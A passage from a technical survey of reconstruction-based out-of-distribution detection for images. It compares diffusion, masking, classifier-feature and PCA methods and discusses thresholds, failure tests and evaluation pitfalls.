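Diffusion models typically use 1,000 noise levels. α shrinks and β grows with each level, until y is almost pure noise. The network receives y and the noise level and predicts the noise, ε̂. The estimate of the clean image is then (y − βε̂)/α. To generate a new image, a sampler starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, running the network at every step.

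A diffusion-based detector starts denoising from a noisy copy of the test image instead of pure noise. If the noise is weak, most of the image survives and the model only has to clean it up, but strong noise hides almost all of the image, so the model generates a different one. The noise therefore limits how much information about the input reaches the model, just as a short code does in an autoencoder.

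White noise has the same power at every frequency, while photographs have most of theirs at low frequencies. The noise therefore drowns fine detail first. Let σ = β/α be the strength of the noise relative to the image. For a Gaussian mode of variance v, it follows from the linear denoiser that Javid and colleagues analyse that the best estimate returns, on average, this fraction of the mode's amplitude:

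v / (v + σ²)

The table applies the formula to the eight-mode image, whose variances are 1/f².

| Frequency | Variance | Returned, σ² = 0.01 | Returned, σ² = 0.1 | Returned, σ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 96% | 71% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.063 | 86% | 38% | 6% |
| 8 | 0.016 | 61% | 14% | 2% |

The model loses half the amplitude at the frequency 1/σ, so quadrupling σ² halves that frequency. The order in which noise obscures the frequencies depends on the data. In images of encrypted traffic, all frequencies are about equally strong, so noise would obscure them all together.

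A single estimate from the network is blurred, but a sampler that removes the noise in many small steps produces a sharp image, so the model has to fill in the lost detail from what it learned about ID images. This might expose simple OOD images, since the model would add texture that they lack.

Under squared error, the ranking is the same whether the model blurs the detail lost to noise or invents new detail. Suppose noise has completely hidden a mode whose variance is v in ID images and w in OOD images. A blurred reconstruction leaves errors of v and w. If the model instead invents detail with the variance typical of ID images, the errors are 2v and w + v. The gap is w − v in both cases, so images with less detail still get lower errors.

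Changing the noise level doesn't help such images either. For Gaussian data with mean zero, Javid and colleagues derive the gap between OOD and ID error for a single estimate. If both distributions have the same modes, it is

Σ (σ² / (v + σ²))² (w − v)

with the sum running over the modes. The squared factor is always positive, so if OOD images have less variance in some modes and no more in any other, their expected error is lower at every noise level. Blurred versions of the eight-mode image, with amplitudes halved at frequencies 4 to 8, have a gap of −0.007 at σ² = 0.01, −0.065 at σ² = 0.1 and −0.115 at σ² = 1. Averaging over noise levels cannot make the gap positive.

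### Reconstructing from many noise levels

Graham and colleagues use diffusion models to avoid tuning a bottleneck for each dataset. An earlier detector, AnoDDPM, had reconstructed from a single noise level, which the builder had to choose. Their detector uses a hundred:

1. Add noise to the test image at 100 levels, spread evenly from almost none to almost complete.
2. Reconstruct the image from each noisy copy.
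3. Compare each reconstruction with the original by mean squared error and by LPIPS, a distance between the features that AlexNet, an image classifier, extracts from the two images.
4. Standardise each of the 200 results by its mean and standard deviation on ID validation images, and average them.

The experiments covered 15 pairs of small-image datasets, some of which matched the ID images with upside-down or mirrored copies. The table gives AUROCs for the pairs whose content differs. The single-level detector is an adaptation of AnoDDPM that uses only squared error.

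| ID data | OOD data | Plain autoencoder | One noise level | 100 levels, squared error | 100 levels, LPIPS | 100 levels, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.750 | 0.918 | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.974 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.032 | 0.378 | 0.402 | 0.985 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.753 | 0.602 | 0.703 | 0.505 | 0.685 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.421 | 0.802 | 0.863 | 0.983 | 0.990 |
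| CelebA | SVHN | 0.027 | 0.673 | 0.775 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.994 | 0.904 | 0.973 | 0.923 | 0.990 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.942 | 0.997 | 0.875 | 0.996 |

Over all 15 pairs, the average AUROC is 0.540 for the plain autoencoder, 0.668 for one noise level, 0.717 for a hundred levels with squared error and 0.795 with LPIPS added. Using many levels helps, but the choice of distance matters more. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers (SVHN) as OOD data, the squared error from a hundred levels is still higher for the CIFAR-10 image in most pairs of images, as the Gaussian formula would suggest. Adding LPIPS corrects this, probably because invented texture on a plain background changes AlexNet's features a lot.

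LPIPS is at chance on faces when CIFAR-10 is the ID data, and it does worse than squared error when SVHN is the ID data. The two distances fail on different dataset pairs, so their average is more dependable than either. But Graham and colleagues scored the plain autoencoder only by squared error, so the comparison does not show how much LPIPS would have reduced its deficit.

Their medical tests used six kinds of scan, such as hand X-rays and head CTs, with each kind in turn as ID data and the other five as OOD data. The diffusion detector's AUROC was at least 0.993 for every kind. Even the plain autoencoder scored between 0.895 and 0.997, so telling these kinds of scan apart is much easier than finding a tumour in one.

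Reconstructions from strong noise contribute little to OOD detection for images of 32 by 32 pixels. When a model trained on house numbers reconstructed new house numbers, they stayed recognisable up to about noise step 500 or 600 of 1,000, while OOD images already looked different after step 100. Beyond about step 700, the output barely resembled the input. Graham and colleagues expect larger images to remain recognisable under stronger noise. Doubling a picture's width and height spreads each feature over four times as many pixels, so the noise in those pixels averages out more.

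The main drawback is the amount of computation. Even with a fast sampler that needs at most 100 steps per reconstruction, the hundred reconstructions take 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 runs of the network per image. Using 25 reconstructions cuts this to 1,225 runs and lowers the average AUROC by only about 0.006. Using 13 cuts it to 637 runs and lowers the average AUROC by about 0.015. Graham and colleagues consider the method suitable for medical imaging, where an answer within minutes may be acceptable, but less suitable for self-driving cars.

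### Adding feature sensitivity

DUO, the detector that Javid and colleagues propose in response to inverted reconstruction errors, also measures how much a diffusion model's internal features change when the input changes slightly.

This can help, for example, when ID values are −1 or 1 and OOD values are 0. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the best denoiser turns a noisy value y into tanh(y). Its expected error is 0.45 on ID values and 0.39 on OOD values, so reconstruction error wrongly ranks ID values as more anomalous. But tanh is steepest at 0, midway between the two ID values, so the denoiser's output is most sensitive to small changes in y there. Its average slope is 0.61 for OOD values and 0.45 for ID values, so the slope correctly ranks OOD values as more anomalous.

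In a real network, DUO measures this sensitivity in one of the layers that build the output:

1. Add noise to the image, run the network and record the layer's features.
2. Move the noisy image a distance of 0.1 in a random direction, then 0.1 the opposite way, and divide the difference between the two sets of features by 0.2. Repeat for 32 directions.
3. Put the 32 responses in a matrix and add up its three largest squared singular values, which measure how strongly the features react along the few directions that affect them most.

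Javid and colleagues measure sensitivity at an intermediate layer because later layers can weaken or cancel the response. In the trained networks they examined, intermediate layers became more sensitive on images of house numbers, while the sensitivity of the final output barely changed or fell.

The final score combines the standardised reconstruction error z_R with the standardised sensitivity z_J:

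S = γ z_R + (1 − γ) z_J

DUO uses 500 ID images to set the layer, the noise levels and γ. It creates stand-ins for OOD data by rotating ID images or turning them upside down, and picks the layer whose sensitivity best distinguishes these from the originals. It keeps three of five weak-to-moderate noise levels, choosing those at which sensitivity varies least between ID images, relative to its mean. Strong noise would be useless because the response no longer depends on the underlying image.

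For γ, let Δ_R and Δ_J be the average rise in each score on the altered images, in ID standard deviations, and let ρ be the correlation between the two scores on ID images. If sensitivity and reconstruction both deserve positive weight, the best choice is

γ = (Δ_R − ρΔ_J) / ((1 − ρ)(Δ_R + Δ_J))

For CIFAR-10, Δ_R is 0.439, Δ_J is 2.629 and ρ is −0.096, which gives a γ of about 0.21. The quality of this weight depends on how well the rotated images stand in for out-of-distribution ones. Rotation makes a photograph of a horse look strange, but it would barely change how a microscope slide or a satellite image looks, because neither has a natural upright orientation.

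The main benchmark has twelve pairs of datasets, and the table gives AUROCs for some of them. It also includes results for EigenScore, the strongest of the earlier detectors on average. EigenScore measures how uncertain a diffusion model is about the clean image and in which directions. Its first author, Shirin Shoushtari, is also an author of DUO.

| ID data | OOD data | Reconstruction alone | Sensitivity alone | DUO | EigenScore |
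|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.148 | 0.988 | 0.986 | 0.810 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.122 | 0.899 | 0.839 | 0.661 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.558 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.888 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.601 | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.880 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.524 | 0.633 | 0.657 | 0.642 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 0.697 | 0.501 | 0.544 | 0.427 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.993 | 0.861 | 0.995 | 0.992 |
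| Average of twelve | | 0.704 | 0.856 | 0.897 | 0.838 |

Reconstruction alone still fails to detect house numbers as OOD. The score is strongly inverted when either CIFAR dataset is the ID data and close to chance when the ID data are faces. It is also near chance when CIFAR-100 is the ID data and CIFAR-10 the OOD data, but in that case because both contain similar small photographs of objects and animals.

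DUO's average AUROC is 0.059 higher than EigenScore's. About two thirds of the total gain comes from the three pairs with house numbers as OOD data, so the improvement is mostly on the simple images that cause inversion. Each test used 500 ID and 500 OOD images, so the smaller differences mean little. At that sample size, an AUROC of around 0.65 has a standard error of nearly 0.02, so DUO and EigenScore are effectively tied on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10.

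Choosing γ without OOD data makes DUO less accurate on some dataset pairs. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, sensitivity alone does better than DUO on house numbers, and reconstruction alone does better on faces. When Javid and colleagues used some face images to choose the detector's layer and noise levels, the AUROC on faces rose from 0.544 to 0.769. The sensitivity measure can therefore help distinguish faces from CIFAR-100 images, but rotated photographs don't show which layer to use.

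On a single A100 GPU, DUO takes 0.28 seconds per image and EigenScore takes 9.48 seconds, about 34 times as long. DUO needs 197 runs of the network and EigenScore needs 7,000, partly because EigenScore estimates its directions of uncertainty by repeated refinement. The detector by Graham and colleagues takes 3.62 seconds and needs 350 runs.

That comparison also shows that averaging over noise levels and distances can fail badly. With ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, a varied collection of photographs, as ID data, the detector by Graham and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.208 on house numbers, although it had done well on them with CIFAR-10 as ID data. DUO reached 0.952, but it still needs a diffusion model trained on the ID data. Training one can take a lot of compute, and may be impossible if those data are scarce.

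### Hiding part of the image

Masking removes pixels instead of adding noise to them. The network has to fill the gap using the rest of the image, so it cannot copy an anomaly that lies inside the hidden region. A large mask also removes the region's low frequencies, including shading and the layout of big shapes, which weak noise would leave almost untouched.

Squared error remains a poor way to judge the result, because it depends on how predictable the hidden region is. If a mask covers half of a uniform grey image, a network that continues the surrounding colour restores it perfectly, even if it has never seen a plain image. If the mask covers a dog's face and the network was trained on dogs, it may draw a convincing face but place the eyes a few pixels from their true position, which produces a large error.

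MoodCat, one of the reconstruction methods in the survey by Yang and colleagues, evaluates the restored image by its meaning. A classifier first assigns the test image to one of the known classes. The detector then hides a random part of the image, and a generative network fills it in to suit that class. If the image belongs to the class, the restored version should match the original in content, even if many pixels differ. If the classifier has labelled a house number as a bird, the visible part conflicts with the label, and the result should match neither the original nor a typical bird.

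MoodCat needs labelled ID data for both the classifier and the generative network. Its performance also depends on the size of the mask. A small mask can miss the unfamiliar object or leave enough of it visible for the network to fill in the rest, while a very large one leaves so little of the original that the network alters even familiar images.

Masking can also work without labels. LMD, a 2023 detector, fills in hidden regions with a diffusion model trained on ID images. In the benchmark by Javid and colleagues, its AUROC on house numbers is 0.821 with CIFAR-10 as ID data and 0.748 with CIFAR-100, so neither result is inverted. It averages 0.771 over the twelve pairs, compared with 0.817 for the detector by Graham and colleagues. It is also by far the slowest method they timed, taking 10,000 network runs and about 190 seconds per image.

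### Comparing an image and its reconstruction through a classifier

A trained classifier turns an image into a list of features before it chooses a class. Zhou's layer-wise method reconstructs such features directly. Jiang, Ge and colleagues, in *READ* (2023), keep an ordinary autoencoder for pixels and use the classifier only to measure its error. They pass both the image x and its reconstruction x̂ through the classifier's feature extractor f and calculate

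d_rec(x) = (f(x) − f(x̂))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − f(x̂))

where Σ is the covariance of ID features within their classes. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the two sets of features. They add it to d_class(x), the squared Mahalanobis distance from f(x) to the mean of the nearest class:

score(x) = d_class(x) + λ d_rec(x)

The method can flag an image as out-of-distribution either because the image resembles no known class or because the autoencoder changes it in a way that affects the classifier.

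Comparing classifier features instead of pixels did not remove the effect of image simplicity. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, Jiang and colleagues found that simple OOD images had lower pixel and feature errors than ID images, OOD images of similar complexity had similar errors, and only more complex ones had higher errors. Blurring a detailed photograph during reconstruction also changes the features the classifier extracts from it.

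They correct for this with the image's file size after lossless compression. If the size is in the normal range for ID images, which excludes the simplest 5% and the most complex 5% of the training set, the weight λ on d_rec is 0.5. Otherwise it is 1. Suppose an ordinary ID image has a d_rec of 10 and a simple OOD image has a d_rec of 6. The weighted values are 5 and 6, so the OOD image now correctly scores higher. If its d_rec were 4, it would still score lower. About one ID image in ten also falls outside the range and gets the full weight, which makes false alarms on those images more likely.

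Jiang and colleagues report each part's contribution with CIFAR-10 as ID data, averaged over nine OOD datasets. The last column is the share of OOD images the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images.

| Score | AUROC | OOD images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction distance alone | 0.754 | 55.3% |
| Class distance alone | 0.902 | 46.3% |
| Sum of the two | 0.908 | 37.6% |
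| With the file-length correction | 0.923 | 33.3% |
| With the correction and input perturbation | 0.934 | 28.5% |

Input perturbation changes each image slightly before scoring, in a direction that tends to help ID images more than OOD ones. Reconstruction adds little to the AUROC but removes a useful share of the errors at this threshold. The complete detector still does badly on CIFAR-100, with an AUROC of 0.792, compared with 0.878 for the classifier's highest class probability alone.

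When Jiang and colleagues retrained the classifier with a different final layer, class distance alone reached 0.972, and adding reconstruction raised this only to 0.975. Reconstruction alone fell to 0.591. The autoencoder adds less when the classifier is better at separating the classes from everything else.

### Why the residual of classifier features misleads

PCA is a way to use reconstruction with a classifier that takes less computation. *Revisit PCA-based technique for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies it to the features from the layer before the classifier's output. For the ResNet50 network, which has 2,048 such features, the method keeps the 256 directions in which ID features vary most. The reconstruction error of a feature vector h is the length of the part of h that these directions don't capture, as in a linear autoencoder.

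One would expect this error to be larger for OOD images, but with ImageNet photographs as ID data, the distributions of ID and OOD errors overlapped almost completely. Guan and colleagues explain why by splitting the error in two. If μ is the mean ID feature vector and θ is the angle between h − μ and its projection onto the retained directions, then

error = ‖h − μ‖ sin θ

The angle to the retained directions is usually smaller for ID images, because those directions fit them better. But ID features also lie farther from the mean, which makes their error larger. Suppose an ID image has a distance of 20 and an angle of 30°, while an OOD image has a distance of 14 and an angle of 45°. Multiplying each distance by the sine of the angle gives errors of 10 and about 9.9, which are nearly equal despite the different angles.

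This resembles the failure of pixel error on simple images, since in both cases ID inputs have more variation for the network to lose. Guan and colleagues leave open why a classifier's features vary more on ID images. Their remedy is to divide the error by the length of the feature vector itself:

r(x) = error / ‖h‖

If the feature vectors in the example have lengths of 25 and 20, the ratios are 0.40 and about 0.50. Division did not help with the blurred eight-mode images, but it helps here because the OOD features have a larger share outside the retained directions.

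The ratio still separates ID and OOD images only weakly, so Guan and colleagues multiply 1 − r by an existing score based on the classifier's outputs f_c, one for each class c:

D(x) = (1 − r(x)) log Σ exp(f_c(x))

The logarithm is large when the classifier responds strongly to at least one class. A high D means that the image looks familiar, whereas a high value of most scores in OOD detection by reconstruction means the opposite. If the logarithm is 10 for the ID image and 9 for the OOD image, D is 6 and 4.5 respectively, and the relative difference grows from 10% to 25%.

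With ResNet50 and ImageNet, the ratio raised this score's average AUROC from 0.862 to 0.888 over four OOD datasets. Adding it to ReAct, a version that limits unusually large feature values, raised the average from 0.930 to 0.958 and reduced the share of accepted OOD images from 31.4% to 18.7%. The largest improvement was on photographs of textures, where ReAct's AUROC rose from 0.898 to 0.960. For one network trained on CIFAR-100, however, adding the ratio to the highest class probability slightly lowered the AUROC, from 0.799 to 0.797.

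The number of retained directions matters much less than the code length of a pixel autoencoder. Performance fell slowly as Guan and colleagues reduced this number, and the detector still worked well when the retained directions held just 70% of the original signal. One reason is that the ratio only adjusts another score, so a poor choice of number has a limited effect on performance.

### Cost, labels and the low-frequency effect

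The table compares what each method asks of the builder and how far its score still depends on fine detail.

| Method | Work per test image | Labels for the ID data | Exposure to the low-frequency effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many noise levels, Graham and colleagues | 637 to 5,050 runs of a diffusion model | Not needed | Strong in squared error, often offset by LPIPS |
| DUO | 197 runs of a diffusion model | Not needed | Strong in reconstruction error, mostly offset by sensitivity |
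| MoodCat | A classifier and a generative network | Needed | Lower, because it compares content |
| READ | An autoencoder and several runs of a classifier | Needed | Present, partly corrected by file length |
| PCA residual divided by feature length | One run of a classifier and about a million multiplications | Needed to train the classifier | No pixel reconstruction, but untested on blur |

AUROCs from different papers are hard to compare, but several papers test CIFAR-10 against house numbers. On this pair, the detector by Graham and colleagues reaches 0.979, DUO 0.986 and READ 0.975. All three get most of their performance from something other than pixel reconstruction. DUO's sensitivity measure reaches 0.988 without any reconstruction error, and in tests by Jiang and colleagues, an existing detector that uses only Mahalanobis distances between classifier features reaches 0.970.

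For a builder who already has a classifier, the PCA residual is the obvious first choice because it needs no new network and takes almost no extra time. Without labels, DUO is the better supported choice, provided there are enough ID data to train a diffusion model. Neither is proven to detect an out-of-focus camera, because the benchmarks for both consist almost entirely of images with different content. A classifier trained to recognise a dog in any photograph may also give a blurred dog much the same features as a sharp one.

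## Setting the threshold and testing the detector

Every detector described so far outputs a score and needs a threshold to decide which images to flag. A builder without OOD examples has to set the threshold using ID data alone. The usual method is to calculate the reconstruction errors of held-out ID images and pick a threshold that only a small share of them exceed. The network usually reconstructs training images better than new ones, so a threshold based on training errors would be too low and cause more false alarms than planned.

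### What the threshold guarantees

Suppose the builder sorts m held-out errors from smallest to largest and uses the k-th as the threshold. If a new ID input comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to fall into any of the m + 1 gaps before, between and after the sorted values. The chance of a false alarm is therefore

(m + 1 − k) / (m + 1)

With 435 held-out images, setting the threshold at the 415th smallest error gives an average false-alarm rate of 21/436, or 4.8%. The average is over all the held-out sets the builder could have drawn, and the true rate for any one set typically differs from it by about one percentage point. Lower rates need more images, and a rate of 0.1% takes 999 even with the largest error as the threshold. The images should also be independent, since 999 consecutive video frames contain much less information than 999 separate scenes.

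The false-alarm rate does not measure how many OOD inputs the detector catches. *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs* sets its threshold for 1% false alarms on target-free data held out from the VAE's training, then measures detection separately for targets of different strengths. In simulations that combined irregular background echoes with receiver noise, the VAE detected weaker targets than a standard adaptive detector could. But on real sea recordings, without extra preprocessing, it needed stronger targets than the standard detector did.

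A single threshold can also produce different false-alarm rates for different groups of ID inputs. In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç and colleagues used 435 held-out images of the digits 4, 5 and 7 to set thresholds on the image error and the code error. They placed both near the 97th percentile, because two thresholds at the 95th would together have caused more than 5% false alarms. On test images, the combined rule flagged 3.8% of the 4s, 8.3% of the 5s and 5.0% of the 7s. Among unfamiliar digits, the image error alone flagged 96.5% of the 2s but only 10.1% of the 9s, a difference that testing on ID data alone would not have revealed.

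The guarantee no longer holds if the ID data change, for instance because a factory installs new lamps. More alarms could mean either more OOD inputs or a shift in the ID inputs, so someone has to look at a sample of the flagged images. If the ID inputs have shifted, the builder needs to set a new threshold using recent ID data.

A detector with a high AUROC can still be slow to raise an alarm if its threshold is very strict. Mittag and colleagues tested detectors on faults in a simulated lunar lander. The detector with the highest average AUROC, 0.874, used the largest error on held-out clean data as its threshold. Each run continued for 334 steps after a fault began, and this detector took an average of 272 steps to raise its first alarm. Another detector, with an average AUROC of 0.839 and a less strict threshold, took 49 steps.

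### How many alarms are correct

Suppose a detector checks 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 80%, it raises 495 false alarms on the 9,900 ID inputs and 80 correct alarms on the OOD inputs. Only 80 of its 575 alarms, or about 14%, are correct.

If π is the share of inputs that are OOD, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

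πd / (πd + (1 − π)a)

On a test set with equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, the same detector's alarms would be correct 94% of the time. The AUROC would be the same in both cases, since it does not depend on how common each kind of input is. For half the alarms to be correct when 1% of inputs are OOD, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8% while the detection rate stayed the same. Raising the threshold usually lowers the detection rate too.

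### A test for each known failure

A test set made from a few unrelated datasets can easily miss cases where reconstruction error fails. Most of these cases are easy to test directly, because the builder can make the test inputs from held-out ID images or from the network itself.

| Test inputs | Warning sign | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| ID images blurred by increasing amounts | The error falls as the blur increases, and the AUROC is below 0.5 | The score mostly measures fine detail |
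| Uniform images, from black to white | The errors are lower than for most ID images | Simplicity lowers the score, or the network copies its inputs |
| ID images with added noise | The mean squared error rises by much less than the variance of the noise | The network copies its inputs |
| Mixtures of images from two ID classes | The errors are no higher than for similar mixtures within one class | The network combines features of different classes |
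| Images decoded from codes far from any ID code | The error is low and the image is unacceptable | The network has a blind spot away from the ID data |
| New data that closely resemble the ID data | The AUROC is near 0.5 | The score misses what distinguishes the two |

The noise test helps interpret a low error on uniform images. A linear autoencoder that compresses n pixels to d numbers removes a fraction 1 − d/n of the energy of white noise. With 784 pixels and a code of 32 numbers, adding noise of variance 0.01 should therefore raise the mean squared error by about 0.0096. If the noise barely raises the error, the network has copied it and probably copies uniform images too. If the network removes the noise but still reconstructs uniform images well, it more likely does so because those images are simple.

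Mixtures need a control because averaging two images reduces contrast. If the images are unrelated, their average has half the variance around the ID mean, which halves the expected error of a linear autoencoder regardless of which classes they come from. The builder should therefore compare averages across classes with averages within a class. Joining the left half of one image to the right half of another preserves contrast but adds a sharp seam that can raise the error by itself.

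A low error on a decoded image does not by itself show a fault. Any network that encodes its own outputs consistently will reproduce them well, and some of those outputs are acceptable inputs, like the diagonal 1 that Bouman and Heskes found. Someone has to look at the images to decide which are acceptable. If the detector also checks the code, the builder should test whether that check catches the unacceptable images. When the code is too long for a grid search, the builder can start with codes partway between those of two ID classes.

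The same OOD dataset can resemble one ID dataset more than another. In the preprint *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) used CLIP, a network that matches images to text, to sort OOD datasets into near, middle and far groups by their resemblance to the ID data. House numbers were in the middle group for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but in the far group for TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. Someone building a detector to inspect one model of metal part should therefore include photographs of a similar model in the test data, even if standard benchmarks already contain "near" datasets.

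Testing each change at several strengths shows whether the score responds to it consistently. When Mittag and colleagues increased an artificial change in the lander's motion from mild to severe, the best detector's AUROC rose steadily from 0.608 to 0.927. An AUROC that falls as the change gets more severe is a warning sign, even if it is still above 0.5.

The test should also include a comparison between two sets of data that contain no OOD examples. Mittag and colleagues compared late steps with early ones in flights without faults. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge, had an AUROC of 0.812, so it was partly detecting the passage of time. Its AUROC on real faults fell from 0.901 to 0.539 when they compared each faulty step with a clean step from the same time in the flight. For images, a builder could compare two ordinary days of production. An AUROC far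 from 0.5 would show that the score responds to something irrelevant.

### Why the average can hide an inversion

A detector can have an average AUROC well above 0.5 across several types of OOD input and still consistently rank one type as more familiar than ID data. For example, a detector with AUROCs of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.15 has the same average as one that scores 0.75 on all four types, but it would accept most inputs of the fourth type.

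The average also depends on the choice of tests. In their photograph experiments, for example, Yamaç and colleagues used one noise setting, seven blur settings, five rain settings and three underwater settings.

| Type of damage | AUROC, plain autoencoder | AUROC, VAE |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Blur | 0.568 | 0.133 |
| Rain | 0.440 | 0.791 |
| Underwater | 0.295 | 0.449 |
| Average of the four types | 0.576 | 0.593 |
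| Average of all 16 settings | 0.504 | 0.452 |

On average, the VAE does better than the plain autoencoder if each type of damage is weighted equally, but worse if each setting is weighted equally. The VAE almost always ranks blurred images the wrong way round, which neither average shows.

If every type of damage is compared with the same ID images, the AUROC for all the OOD images pooled together is exactly the average of the separate AUROCs, weighted by the number of OOD images of each type. Pooling therefore does not help, because the average can hide a low AUROC. A builder should report every result separately and pay most attention to the lowest.

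### How evaluations flatter a detector

Many published detectors get part of their performance from choices that a builder could not make without OOD examples. One such choice is to tune the bottleneck size separately for each pair of datasets. In Cai and colleagues' medical experiments, using a 16-number code for all four datasets gives an average AUROC of 0.731, while using the best size for each gives 0.760. A denoiser's noise level can matter even more, since changing it can turn an inverted score into a nearly perfect one. A fairer test fixes one setting for all pairs in advance, or chooses it by a rule that depends only on the ID data.

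Choosing when to stop training has a similar effect. In their one-class benchmarks, Yamaç and colleagues treat one class as ID data and the others as anomalies. They train the main autoencoder for 2,000 iterations and validate it every 20, which gives 100 checkpoints. Following the protocol of an earlier method, they pick the checkpoint that does best on validation data containing both ID images and anomalies, then report its result on separate test data.

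This procedure does not favor checkpoints that score well on the test images by chance, because those images are separate. If all 100 checkpoints had a true AUROC of 0.70 and independent measurement errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, choosing the best one on the test set would make it appear to reach about 0.725. But the validation anomalies come from the same classes as the test anomalies, so validation results still indicate when to stop training to detect those classes. This can be valuable because detection can get worse while the training loss keeps improving, as it did in You and colleagues' 15-category runs. Yamaç and colleagues also used validation results to choose how strongly push-pull training separates a reconstruction from its damaged input.

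Their test on heart records also uses information that would be unavailable in real use. They flag the 15% of test records with the highest errors, then calculate F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies that the detector catches. This threshold depends on the whole test set, so a hospital that examines one patient at a time could not apply it, and a builder who doesn't know how common anomalies are would have no reason to choose 15%.

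Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier avoid this problem by using only ID validation data to choose settings and decide when to stop training. If a builder has some OOD examples, a reasonable compromise is to tune on some kinds and test on others, for example blurred images for tuning and rainy images for testing.

Results also need several random seeds. On the heart records, Yamaç and colleagues report the following averages over ten seeds:

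| Network | Mean F1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.608 | 0.073 |
| Push-pull | 0.677 | 0.058 |
| Push-pull with a second autoencoder | 0.708 | 0.058 |

The gap between the last two is only about half the standard deviation, so a single run of each could easily reverse their order. The second autoencoder is trained on top of a push-pull network with the same seed, so comparing the two seed by seed would be more informative than comparing the averages. All seeds also used the same split into training, validation and test data, so the spread does not measure how much the results would vary with different data.

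The variation can be much larger for one kind of anomaly than for another. Over 12 runs on the digits 4, 5 and 7, the share of digits that the image error flagged had a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points for 2s and 9.4 points for 1s. Testing several seeds shows how reliable a training method is, but the builder still has to run the failure tests on the network that will be deployed.

### Results on images

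OpenOOD is a benchmark with fixed combinations of ID and OOD datasets. *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues, 2025) uses it to test ProtoDistVAE, a VAE that classifies an image by how close its code is to a learned prototype for each class. Following Zhou's two conditions for a valid reconstruction score, the detector uses both the code's distances to the prototypes and the LPIPS reconstruction error. It puts the two on a common scale using ID validation data and takes the larger as its score.

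The table compares its AUROC with those of two detectors that use an ordinary classifier. The nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance from an image's features to those of training images, and the maximum-logit detector uses the classifier's largest output before conversion to probabilities.

| ID data | OOD data | ProtoDistVAE | Nearest neighbour | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Near | 0.999 | 0.965 | 0.925 |
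| MNIST | Far | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.800 | 0.905 | 0.861 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.906 | 0.928 | 0.888 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.653 | 0.799 | 0.810 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.742 | 0.822 | 0.786 |
| ImageNet | Near | 0.696 | 0.808 | 0.736 |
| ImageNet | Far | 0.801 | 0.980 | 0.923 |

ProtoDistVAE had the best results on handwritten digits of the nine methods compared. Orglmeister and colleagues describe it as on par with the others on CIFAR-10, but its near-OOD result there was the second lowest of the nine. On CIFAR-100, it correctly classified only 48.8% of ID images, compared with at least 71.7% for the other methods. Orglmeister and colleagues suggest that classifying images may interfere with estimating the ID region, and vice versa, when both use the same code space and there are many classes. They also suggest that larger images are harder to reconstruct.

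The results for the other methods come from the original OpenOOD publication, so differences in networks and training could explain part of the gap. ProtoDistVAE also uses class labels and distances between codes, so even its success on digits can't be attributed to reconstruction error alone. DUO, which adds a second score to diffusion reconstruction error, did much better than that error alone.

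### Results on classifier features

Reconstruction works better on classifier features. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on four sets of small photographs, including the PCA reconstruction error of a classifier's features and a nonlinear version that uses kernel PCA. They trained a convolutional network, VGG-13, from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer, with five seeds for each training method.

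The scores were ranked by AUGRC, which is the probability that an input is a failure and the detector accepts it, averaged over all thresholds, so lower values are better. Statistical tests then identified groups of scores that were indistinguishable from the best one. On the fine-tuned transformers, scores based on reconstruction or residuals were in a leading group at every distance from the ID data. Kernel PCA was in the leading group for three of the four ID datasets at middle distance. On the convolutional networks, scores based on the classifier's outputs led on near-OOD data, and scores that measure angles or distances between features became more competitive on data farther away.

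Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate this difference to the geometry of the features. In the convolutional networks, the average features of each class closely matched the classifier's weights for that class. The mismatch, which is 0 for perfect alignment, was 0.03 to 0.13 in these networks and 0.85 to 1.27 in the transformers. Reconstruction scores did better where the alignment was weak, but this correlation across trained networks does not establish the cause.

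Using separate principal components for each predicted class, instead of one set for all classes, improved PCA reconstruction error in all 32 comparisons on the convolutional networks and in 26 of 32 on the transformers. This version is also worth trying for anyone who tries the PCA residual. The 22 scores tested did not include pixel autoencoders, so these results don't cover them.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict which detectors would work well for a new classifier, using only its feature geometry and no OOD data. They trained their predictor on VGG-13 networks, then used it to shortlist about eight of the 22 detectors for each ResNet-18 network, another convolutional design. The performance gap between the best shortlisted detector and the best available one was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single detector used for every network.

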